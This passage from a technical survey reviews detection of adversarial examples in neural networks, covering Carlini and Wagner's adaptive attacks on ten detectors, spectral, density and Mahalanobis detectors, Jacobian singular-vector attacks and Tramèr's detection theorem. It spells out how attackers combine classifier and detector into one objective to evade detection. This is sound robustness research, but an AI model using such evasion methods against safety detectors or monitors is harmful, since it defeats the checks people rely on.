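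Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered activations were outliers. They used probabilistic PCA to fit a Gaussian to the activations of 15 clean images similar to each guide image, and the altered images fitted this local model well. Images made with Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which targets the label, did not fit the corresponding model around their nearest neighbour. Li and Li had trained their detector on images from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, so it may have learned to detect a pattern specific to that attack.

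If the activations matched exactly, a detector using only that layer would give the altered source and the guide the same score, so it could flag the altered image only by also flagging the guide, an ordinary photograph. Real matches are approximate, and the remaining 12% matters for a spectral detector. Euclidean distance counts every direction equally, so some of the remainder could lie along low-variance components, where a tiny shift amounts to many standard deviations. A Gaussian fitted to 15 images gives little information about most of the 4,096 directions. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can make activations look broadly normal, but not that a PCA detector would miss the result. Sabour and colleagues left training a detector to future work.

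The attack was less effective at the second convolutional layer, where the same budget reduced the distance only to 66% of its original value. A detector that also uses early layers therefore has a larger difference to detect. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack worked for some images, but others needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) introduced an attack that no longer needs a guide image and moves an input's activations step by step towards any values the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) used this attack against OpenMax, a method that rejects inputs whose raw class scores look unfamiliar. OpenMax is outside the network, so an attacker cannot compute gradients through the whole system in the usual way, but can still steer the scores that OpenMax receives. This undermines Li and Li's argument that minima,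 maxima and percentiles protect a detector by blocking its gradient, because an attacker who knows what normal activations look like can aim for those activations without using the detector's gradient.

### One objective for the classifier and the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They ran their own $L_2$ attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, always aiming for a particular wrong class. Where the method allowed, they tried attackers with zero, perfect and limited knowledge of the detector. They measured robustness by distortion, the average $L_2$ length of the perturbation the attack needs. A defence that attackers can always evade may still be useful if it forces them to change the image visibly.

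In a talk on the study, Carlini and Wagner wrote the adaptive attack in its simplest form as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + L(x') + M(x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original image, $L$ is low when the classifier makes the desired mistake, and $M$ is low when the detector accepts the input. The difficulty lies in choosing terms that gradient descent can handle. For a detector that is itself a neural network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class:

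$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes,} \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for class } N+1. \end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ gives the classifier's raw scores, and $Z_D$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the input. If the classifier's scores are 6, 4 and 1 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores 9 and wins, so the combined system rejects the input. If the detector's score is −0.5 instead, the extra class scores 3 and the first class wins. An input that $G$ assigns to the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled both networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack can run on $G$ without modification, because multiplying by the largest class score keeps the detector's contribution on the same scale as the class scores.

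A badly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong, as one of the ten cases showed. The detector runs the classifier many times on the same input with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner put this variation into $G$, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The variation ranged over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance it against the distance term. They then left the detector's score out and searched for an input that many copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all mislabel in the same way. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failure to evade their own detector may likewise reflect a poor objective rather than a strong detector.

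The table gives the results for all ten. A pair such as "62% at 37%" means a true positive rate of 62% at a false positive rate of 37%.

| Detector or defence | Unaware Carlini–Wagner attack | Attack with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST: 98.5% detected; CIFAR-10: 70% at 40% | Always succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network on the pixels | MNIST: 98% detected; CIFAR-10: 70% at 40% | Always succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.05 → 2.31 |
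| Second network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% at 28% | Succeeds; CIFAR-10 distortion 0.169 → 0.227 |
| PCA of the pixels | Works on MNIST; no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds without changing the late components |
| Classifier limited to the leading components | No separate result | Succeeds; MNIST distortion rises nearly threefold at most |
| PCA of hidden layers | First stage: MNIST 62% at 37%; CIFAR-10 56% at 40% | No result |
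| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Fails with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No result |
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; MNIST distortion 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout randomisation | MNIST: 75% detected; CIFAR-10: 95% | 98% success; distortion 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST, about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | 80% of barely successful attacks stop working | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

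Attackers who did not know a detector's parameters did nearly as well as those who did. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other. Against the retrained classifier, attacks built on the attacker's own copy succeeded 98% of the time, with a distortion of 5.3 versus 5.1 for an unprotected network. Against dropout, 90% of the attacks transferred, and 98% did once the distortion rose to 4.23.

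### Why PCA worked on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner began by confirming Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding. They computed the average size of each principal-component coefficient for clean and for adversarial MNIST digits. The averages matched on the early components but differed greatly on the late ones.

This is because each MNIST image is a smaller digit centred on a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. PCA orders directions by variance, so directions made of pixels that never change come last. In a data set of three-pixel images whose third pixel is always 0, for example, the last principal axis is (0, 0, 1). On MNIST, the last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance.

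Whitening turns this into an enormous signal. A component with $10^{-30}$ of the total variance has a standard deviation $10^{-15}$ times the typical distance between an image and the mean. If an attack moves the image along that component by a thousandth of the typical distance, the whitened coefficient moves by $10^{12}$ standard deviations. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST score used the last 85 coefficients, and 74 of them belonged to these nearly empty components, so the score in effect tested whether the image's margin had been changed. This accounts for their adversarial digits that scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average.

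An attacker can avoid the check by leaving the margin blank. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so they have no such margin. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset.

That result seems to contradict the AUCs of 1.000 and 0.928 that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on CIFAR-10. The size of the perturbations probably explains much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM step of 10 brightness levels has an $L_2$ length of about 2.2, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average length of only 0.169 to fool an unprotected network. Cheng and colleagues' later success with low-variance coefficients on CIFAR-10 also suggests that many attacks not designed to evade the detector leave an excess in those coefficients. The blank margin of MNIST images explains the MNIST result, but not every result of this kind.

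Carlini and Wagner gave a more general refutation with an adaptive attack that perturbed only the first $k$ principal components. They still found adversarial examples, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector did not flag them.

They studied the restriction most closely on Bhagoji and colleagues' defence, in which the classifier ignores the late components. They trained 26 small, fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components of each MNIST digit. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack, needing nearly three times as much distortion as the network with all 784, but it was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network. To separate the effect of the projection from that of the architecture, they projected digits onto the leading components, converted them back into images and trained a convolutional network on the result. It was no more robust than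 one trained on the original digits. This suggests that adversarial examples don't depend on the late components, since removing them should otherwise have made the attack much harder.

### PCA of hidden layers fails against a stronger unaware attack

The cascade that Li and Li built on hidden activations failed even against an attack not designed to defeat it. Carlini and Wagner replaced the older L-BFGS attack with their own and trained the detector on examples of the new attack. The first stage caught 62% of the adversarial digits on MNIST but also flagged 37% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 56% and 40%. Carlini and Wagner put the false positive rate of the whole cascade at 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

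The cascade figures are less certain than the first-stage figures because they depend on the rule for combining stages, which the two papers describe differently. Suppose each stage wrongly flagged 37% of clean inputs, independently of the others. Under Carlini and Wagner's rule, which rejects an input if any stage flags it, six stages would reject 94% of clean inputs, close to the reported rate. Under Li and Li's rule, which rejects an input only if every stage flags it, five such stages would reject fewer than 1% of clean inputs but catch only 9% of adversarial ones. Li and Li avoided missing so many adversarial inputs by setting each threshold so that 97% or 98% of them passed to the next stage, but a weak stage with such a threshold also passes on most clean inputs, so neither rule can turn stages this weak into a useful detector.

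The original result also differs between the papers. Li and Li reported that the first layer could clear more than 80% of *clean* images without clearing any adversarial ones, but Carlini and Wagner described it as detecting 80% of *adversarial* images with no false positives.

Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the experiments on ImageNet, the dataset Li and Li had designed the cascade for. They noted that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, but a classifier can be easy to fool and still produce distinguishable activations for clean and adversarial inputs. Li and Li's AUC of more than 0.90 against DeepFool on ImageNet therefore still holds, but only for one attack that does not take the detector into account. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests show that the cascade's statistics do not separate clean and adversarial inputs in general.

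### A learned detector on the inner layers

PCA may have been too crude a summary of the activations. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) instead trained a neural network to detect adversarial images from the activations. They froze a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, attached a small convolutional network to one of its inner layers, and trained this second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. On test sets with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, its accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

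Metzen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which few of the early papers did. They changed the basic iterative method so that each step follows a mixture of two gradients:

$$x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x'_t + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}})\big]\Big\}.$$

The first gradient raises the classifier's loss, and the second raises the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", which makes the detector more likely to accept the image. With the weight $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a budget of one brightness level, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance, and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly.

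Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and confirmed that it caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against their own attack, which did not account for the detector, the best detector they could train had a true positive rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. Training was difficult and highly sensitive to the settings, so a better version may exist. Their adaptive attack, which used the combined function $G$, then defeated the detector completely. The average distortion rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. In the limited-knowledge test on MNIST, 84% of the attacks transferred from one detector to another trained on different data, and 98% transferred when the distortion increased by a further 28%.

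Metzen and colleagues had proposed a remedy that Carlini and Wagner did not report testing. Metzen's group trained the detector against the mixed-gradient attack, generating new examples as the detector changed, and its accuracy then stayed above 70% for every value of $\sigma$. This is much better than chance but far from usable, and the result covers only the kind of attack used in training.

### Kernel density: when adversarial examples look more typical

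Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how crowded the region around an input's activations is. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, $t$ the class that the network assigns to $x$, and $X_t$ the training images of that class. The kernel density score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

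A low score means that few training images of the class have similar activations. For example, if a layer has one unit, the two training images have activations 0 and 1, and the width $\sigma$ is 1, then an input with activation 0.5 scores 0.78 and one with activation 3 scores 0.009. The detector flags inputs that score below a threshold. It relies on the same assumption as the PCA detectors, that adversarial activations lie away from clean ones, but it is not a spectral method.

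Carlini and Wagner found that the expectation holds on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they compared the original's score with that of the closest adversarial example. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example scored higher, meaning that, by this measure, its activations were more typical of the wrong class than the original's were of the right one. Changing the detection threshold would not fix this problem.

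Feinman and colleagues had reported the opposite on the same data set. With a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible, 92.4% of their adversarial examples had lower density scores than the originals. The size of the perturbations doesn't fully explain this result. Their average $L_2$ length was 2.70, but when Feinman and colleagues stopped the basic iterative method as soon as the label changed, the average length was only 0.48 and 76.4% of the examples still scored lower. The classifiers also differed in accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 82.6% for Feinman and colleagues and 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner. Whether an adversarial example looks typical seems to depend on both the attack and the classifier, which makes density an unreliable signal even when nobody tries to evade it.

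On MNIST, where the detector did work, Carlini and Wagner attacked it in two steps. They first found an ordinary adversarial digit, then adjusted it until its density exceeded that of half the training images. This raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded with the same distortion.

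Changing how the classifier is trained can also make this attack's perturbations more visible. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied the attack to two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with the standard loss and the other with a modified loss. The adversarial images looked the same as the originals for the first network but contained clearly visible noise for the second. The paper also tested attacks that exploit the modified loss, and they worked less well.

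### What the attacks prove

One image can refute the claim that every adversarial example carries a given trace, if it looks like the original, the classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it. Carlini and Wagner produced such images against detectors that used the late principal components of the pixels, density in the last hidden layer, or whatever trace Metzen and colleagues' first detector had learned. For PCA of hidden layers, they showed only that an attack not designed to evade the detector leaves too weak a trace for detection on two data sets of small images.

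Carlini and Wagner concluded that there are, "so far", no known intrinsic properties that separate adversarial examples from ordinary images, which does not prove that every possible signal must fail. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors without the original code. They did not consider dropout randomisation completely broken, although their attacks on it remained imperceptible on CIFAR-10. For new detectors, they recommended testing with a strong iterative attack, optimising against the classifier and detector together, evaluating on more than MNIST, and reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

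A later theorem helps explain why detection is so hard. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier keeps its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, where by assumption the system correctly labels every input it accepts, so the new classifier's label is correct.

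The search is far too slow to use with a real network, but the theorem gives a way to judge claims about detectors. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection, and Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

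Some guarantees are possible in practice if the defender limits their scope. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector for attacks within an $L_2$ budget that the defender announces in advance. The detector relies on limits on how fast a network's outputs can change rather than on anomalies in the activations. The formal guarantee covers only the inputs that the method can certify. For standard pretrained networks, where no global limit is available, the evidence that the detector rejects successful attacks is experimental.

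## 2017–2020: how a small input change grows along particular directions inside a network

Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could avoid several of the reported traces, but their tests did not explain why a tiny input change alters hidden activations so much. Work from 2017 onwards studied this using a layer's Jacobian, whose singular vectors show which input changes the layer magnifies most. Detecting the resulting change in activations also depends on how activations vary across clean inputs.

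### The first-order picture

Let $h(x)$ be the activations of one layer and $J$ its Jacobian at the image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$h(x+\delta) \approx h(x) + J\delta, \qquad J\delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top \delta)\,u_i.$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ of $J$ are directions in pixel space, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are directions in activation space. $J$ maps the part of the perturbation along $v_i$ to the direction $u_i$ and multiplies it by $\sigma_i$. Among all perturbations of a given length, one along $v_1$ therefore changes the layer's activations most, by $\sigma_1$ times its length.

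This explains much of the difference between adversarial changes and random noise. Random noise is spread over all the pixel directions, so with $n$ pixel values its squared length is multiplied by $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/n$ on average. Suppose a layer has ten singular values of 10 and the rest are zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, random noise shrinks to about 0.57 times its original length at that layer, while a perturbation along $v_1$ grows tenfold.

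The calculation is strictly valid only for infinitesimal changes, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) notes when applying it to neural-network models of the brain. It also maximises the total change in a layer, whereas an attacker wants to change the label. A large hidden change does not help the attacker if the later layers do not carry it through to the output.

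### Attacks built from singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets tested whether maximising the hidden change is enough to fool a classifier. To find one pattern that works on many images, they stacked the Jacobians of one hidden layer for 64 images into a tall matrix and solved

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\; \lVert J\varepsilon \rVert_{10} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \varepsilon \rVert_\infty = 10,$$

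where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The maximum norm matches the usual pixel budget. The norm on the left adds up tenth powers instead of squares, so the largest activation changes dominate it. For an early layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, the stacked matrix would fill about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets never formed it. They used a power method, which needs only the products of the matrix and its transpose with a vector, and standard deep-learning software can compute those by differentiation.

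They added each pattern to 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted how often the predicted label changed. The best patterns changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50, although the attack never used a label. Sixteen images were enough to compute a pattern that changed 56% of labels on VGG-19. The patterns also transferred between networks, and some worked better on another network than that network's own pattern did.

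However, a larger singular value did not reliably mean that a pattern changed more labels. In VGG-16, the pattern from a layer with a value of 1,166 changed 52% of labels, while those from layers with values of 2,200 and 6,283 changed 39% and 50%. Khrulkov and Oseledets saw a rough correspondence between whole networks, with ResNet-50 having much smaller values and lower fooling rates. This correspondence is uncertain for the two VGG networks. In all four layers that they tabulated for both, VGG-16 had the larger singular value, but VGG-19 had the higher best fooling rate. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) presents a later version of the method, whose patterns alter only some of the pixels.

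In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) presented an attack that forces a network's top-ranked classes to match a chosen list in order, for example car, tree, table. At each step, the attack approximates the network by a linear function and builds a matrix $A$ whose rows describe how each required ordering responds to changes in the pixels. It then solves for a small image change that satisfies all the requirements, and repeats. Each solution is a linear combination of the right singular vectors of $A$ that have non-zero singular values. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, with lists of 1 to 30 classes. It consistently outperformed the previous best method on a score that combined success rate and perturbation size.

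The description in terms of singular vectors follows largely from linear algebra. Any part of the perturbation perpendicular to every row of $A$ has no first-order effect on the ranking and only adds length, so the shortest solution leaves it out, apart from adjustments to keep pixel values in range. With a single requirement, $A$ has one row and the answer is DeepFool's formula. With several requirements that must hold exactly, $A\delta = b$, the shortest solution is

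$$\delta = \sum_{\sigma_i > 0} \frac{u_i^\top b}{\sigma_i}\, v_i.$$

Here the singular values appear in the denominator. The earlier weight matrix has singular values 3 and 1 for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). To raise the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the attacker needs $\delta = (0.67, -0.33)$, which has a component of 0.24 along (1, 1) and 0.71 along (1, −1), the weaker direction. An attack that only needs a large hidden change uses the top singular vector, but one that needs a precise change may rely more on weaker ones.

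### Why ordinary attacks find the top singular vectors

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, examined which of these patterns ordinary projected gradient descent produces. Each step of the attack runs the image forward through the network and then passes a gradient backward. In a linear network, these two passes multiply by $J$ and then by $J^\top$, as the power method does to find the top singular vector. With the same 2 × 2 matrix and a starting direction of (1, 0), one forward and backward pass gives (5, 4), and a second gives (41, 40), which is almost in the direction (1, 1). The fast gradient sign method makes only one forward and backward pass, which generally gives a poor approximation to the top singular vector.

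Roth and colleagues proved an exact version of this correspondence for an attack that maximises the distance between the network's clean and perturbed outputs. The proof assumes that the perturbations are too small to switch any unit on or off, and that the attack's step size tends to infinity. They also computed the full singular value decomposition of the Jacobian at the last hidden layer of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular vectors, and the alignment weakened as the singular values decreased.

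Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, greatly reduced these singular values. Penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value at the training images had a similar effect and made the network equally robust. Penalising the singular values of the weight matrices had almost no effect on the Jacobian's spectrum or on robustness. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reported that, on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the overall size of the Jacobian on perturbed digits, although the training objective did not include it. These results are stronger evidence than the alignment alone that the spectrum near the data is causally connected to vulnerability.

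Roth and colleagues found that the linear approximation stayed accurate in adversarially trained networks for perturbations up to the size used in training, but became inaccurate at much smaller perturbations in ordinary networks, which are easier to attack. In ordinary networks, the largest singular value also rose as the input moved away from the clean image.

That rise suggests a detector based on the Jacobian at the received input. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, tried one on language models, using the ratio of the Jacobian's largest singular value to a low one. The AUC was 0.75 against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, and 0.72 against TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Against PWWS it was 0.59 (p = 0.29), which is compatible with chance. The direction of the effect is unclear, because the abstract reports lower ratios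 in the early layers for attacked text, while the slides report higher ratios in the twelfth layer and no signal in layers 1 to 9. Replacing a word is also a jump in the input, so the first-order argument applies only loosely.

### Why small singular values change most in relative terms

The singular values of one input's activation matrix are a different object from those of the Jacobian. Let $A$ now be the matrix of clean activations, for example channels by positions, and let $E$ be the change that the perturbation causes. Weyl's inequality states that

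$$\lvert \sigma_i(A+E) - \sigma_i(A) \rvert \;\leq\; \lVert E \rVert_2 \qquad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\lVert E \rVert_2$ is the spectral norm of $E$, its own largest singular value. The same limit applies to every singular value, whatever its size. If $A$ has singular values 10 and 1 and $E$ has spectral norm 0.5, each value can move by at most 0.5. That is 5% of the first and 50% of the second.

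Kumar used this inequality to justify the detector that sums an image's small squared singular values. To first order, the $i$-th singular value changes by $u_i^\top E v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are now the singular vectors of $A$. Kumar also cited a bound by Wedin, under which singular vectors can rotate most when their singular values are close together, as the small ones usually are in photographs. Kumar applied both results to pixels, but they hold for any matrix, including a matrix of hidden activations.

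Neither result is specific to adversarial perturbations. Sensor noise, image compression or a slight change in lighting also adds some matrix $E$, and the same inequality holds. If a 64 × 1,024 activation matrix contains only independent noise with standard deviation $s$, all 64 singular values should lie between about $24s$ and $40s$, according to random matrix theory. Adding such noise to a clean matrix with only a few large singular values would raise the near-zero ones to roughly that range.

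A rise in the small singular values is therefore evidence that something has changed, but only weak evidence that the change was an attack. An experiment that aims to show a specifically adversarial signature has to compare attacked inputs with inputs given equally large but harmless changes, preferably at the layer where the detector operates. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and found that FGSM affected the axis of least variance more than random noise did.

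### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how unusual an input's activations are for the nearest class. They computed the mean activations $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $C$ that all the classes share. The score at a layer is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

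$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top C^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The formula is easier to read along the principal axes. Write $C = V\Lambda V^\top$, with axes $v_i$ and variances $\lambda_i$. Then $C^{-1} = V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top$, and for the closest class

$$d^2(x) = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad z_i = v_i^\top(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The score divides each squared coordinate by the variance of clean data along that axis. In the earlier two-unit example, the mean was (5, 5) and the variances were 12 and 1.33. The inputs (7, 7) and (7, 3) are equally far from the mean, but the first scores 0.67 and the second 6.0. Every axis contributes 1 on average for clean inputs, however small its variance, so an axis that hardly affects the label counts as much as one that largely determines it.

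The detector thus closely resembles Hendrycks and Gimpel's whitened coefficients, but it is applied to hidden layers and adjusted for class. It can detect a perturbation that lies mainly outside the low-variance components. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and an attack moves the activations by (0.99, 0.1). Nearly all the movement is along the first axis, but it is only about 0.1 standard deviations there, compared with a full standard deviation along the second. An attack can therefore follow the Jacobian's top singular vectors and still be easiest to detect in low-variance components.

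Lee and colleagues combined the scores of several layers in a logistic regression and tested this detector on small colour images against FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which target only the classifier. An attacker with perfect knowledge could also add $d^2$ to the attack's objective, because the score is a smooth function of the activations wherever the closest class stays the same. The attack of Sabour and colleagues already minimises the Euclidean distance to another image's activations, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would make it minimise the distance that this detector uses.

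An attacker may be able to evade the detector without weakening the attack much, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance components contain hardly any class information. But the attacker can change the activations only by changing pixels, which makes evasion harder, particularly when the detector uses several layers at once. Detection rates for attacks that were not designed to evade the detector do not show how much harder it is.

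### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at the distances from an input's activations to those of its neighbours. The idea comes from counting points. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in about four times as many points, and in a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in about eight times as many. The rate of growth thus indicates the dimension of the data around a point. If $r_1 \leq \dots \leq r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

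$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If an input's nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.4. If they are at 3, 3.5 and 4, the estimate is 7.1, because none are close by and all three are at similar distances. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to resemble the second case, since an attack moves an input off the region that clean data occupy. They computed the estimate at every layer, using neighbours from small batches of clean data, and trained a logistic regression on the results. They labelled noisy images as harmless in the training data, which addresses the objection that any disturbance might raise the estimate.

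Like the kernel density score, the estimate is not a spectral measure. Ma and colleagues also ran an attack that included the estimate in its objective, and reported that the attack failed. Selecting the nearest neighbours makes such an objective hard to optimise with gradients, so the failure is only weak evidence that the estimate can withstand attacks designed against it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, evaded the detector with an attack that took no account of it. They used the Carlini–Wagner objective with a larger $\kappa$, which makes the network more confident in its mistake. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum pixel change of 0.031, they reported 5% accuracy for the defended system. The detector had learned to recognise low-confidence attacks, in which the input barely crosses into the wrong class and may lie between clusters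 of clean activations. An input that goes further can end up among the activations of its new class.

### Imposing a spectrum during training

If the spectrum of the activations controlled vulnerability, changing it through training should change a network's robustness. In *Learning Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and Torr (2018) pushed activations towards a small number of directions by penalizing the distance between each activation vector and its projection onto a low-dimensional subspace. They learned the subspace along with the network. Restricting the weights would not have been enough, because setting negative values to zero can raise the rank of the activations. For example, the rows (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) are multiples of each other, but they become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are not.

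The penalty hardly affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier with two penalised layers reached 92%, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary one. Sanyal and colleagues then measured how large a perturbation, as a fraction of the image's length, was needed to fool each network on more than 99% of images. They attacked the low-rank networks both directly and with perturbations made for the ordinary network.

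| Attack | Ordinary network | One low-rank layer: direct, transferred | Two low-rank layers: direct, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.17, 0.047 | 0.18, 0.055 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 0.024 | 0.11, 0.18 | 0.098, 0.20 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.021 | 0.060, 0.056 | 0.076, 0.075 |

On these figures, the gain in robustness against DeepFool is at most about 3.4-fold, although the direct attack suggests an elevenfold gain. A perturbation made for a different network fooled the two-layer version at 0.055, less than a third of what the direct attack needed. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so DeepFool must have missed smaller perturbations. Sanyal and colleagues ran the transferred attacks to check for this problem, called gradient masking. A stronger direct attack might reduce the estimated gain further.

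In their control experiment, a network with an explicit low-rank layer, which confines activations to a few directions, was no more robust than the ordinary network. Low rank alone does not produce the benefit, which seems to depend on how the penalty affects training.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, started from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, where the $n$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix was roughly proportional to $1/n$. For example, the 100th eigenvalue was about one tenth the size of the 10th. They trained artificial networks on MNIST, without adversarial images, and penalised them for departing from this pattern after the 10th eigenvalue. They then tested the networks against FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks.

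Imposing the $1/n$ pattern made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units significantly more robust to both attacks. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, imposing the pattern on the last layer alone made no difference, but imposing it on all three helped. In a small convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough. Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second hidden layer of the deeper networks, and the fully connected network became more fragile. Restoring the $1/n$ pattern in its last layer did not reverse this. Whitening also magnifies perturbations along low-variance directions before the next layer receives them.

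The two studies changed the spectrum in opposite ways, but both reported greater robustness. Sanyal and colleagues concentrated the activations in fewer directions, while Nassar and colleagues' one-layer network with the $1/n$ pattern used many more directions than its ordinary counterpart. Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. These were more robust to attack than the $1/n$ networks, although their eigenvalues did not follow that pattern. Robustness therefore appears to depend more on how strongly a network responds to small input changes than on the spectrum of its clean activations.

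### A detector based on the layers' own singular vectors

A master's thesis from the University of Bologna returned to detection in July 2026. Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, took the axes from each layer's weights. The method writes the layer as a matrix, computes its singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, and projects the activations entering the layer onto the columns of $V$. The score is the energy in the last 100 components:

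$$E(x) = \sum_{i=d-99}^{d} \big(v_i^\top h(x)\big)^2.$$

These are the directions that the layer magnifies least. They are not necessarily the directions along which clean activations vary least, so "tail" means something different here than in the PCA detectors. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, use similar directions to attack models that handle both images and text.

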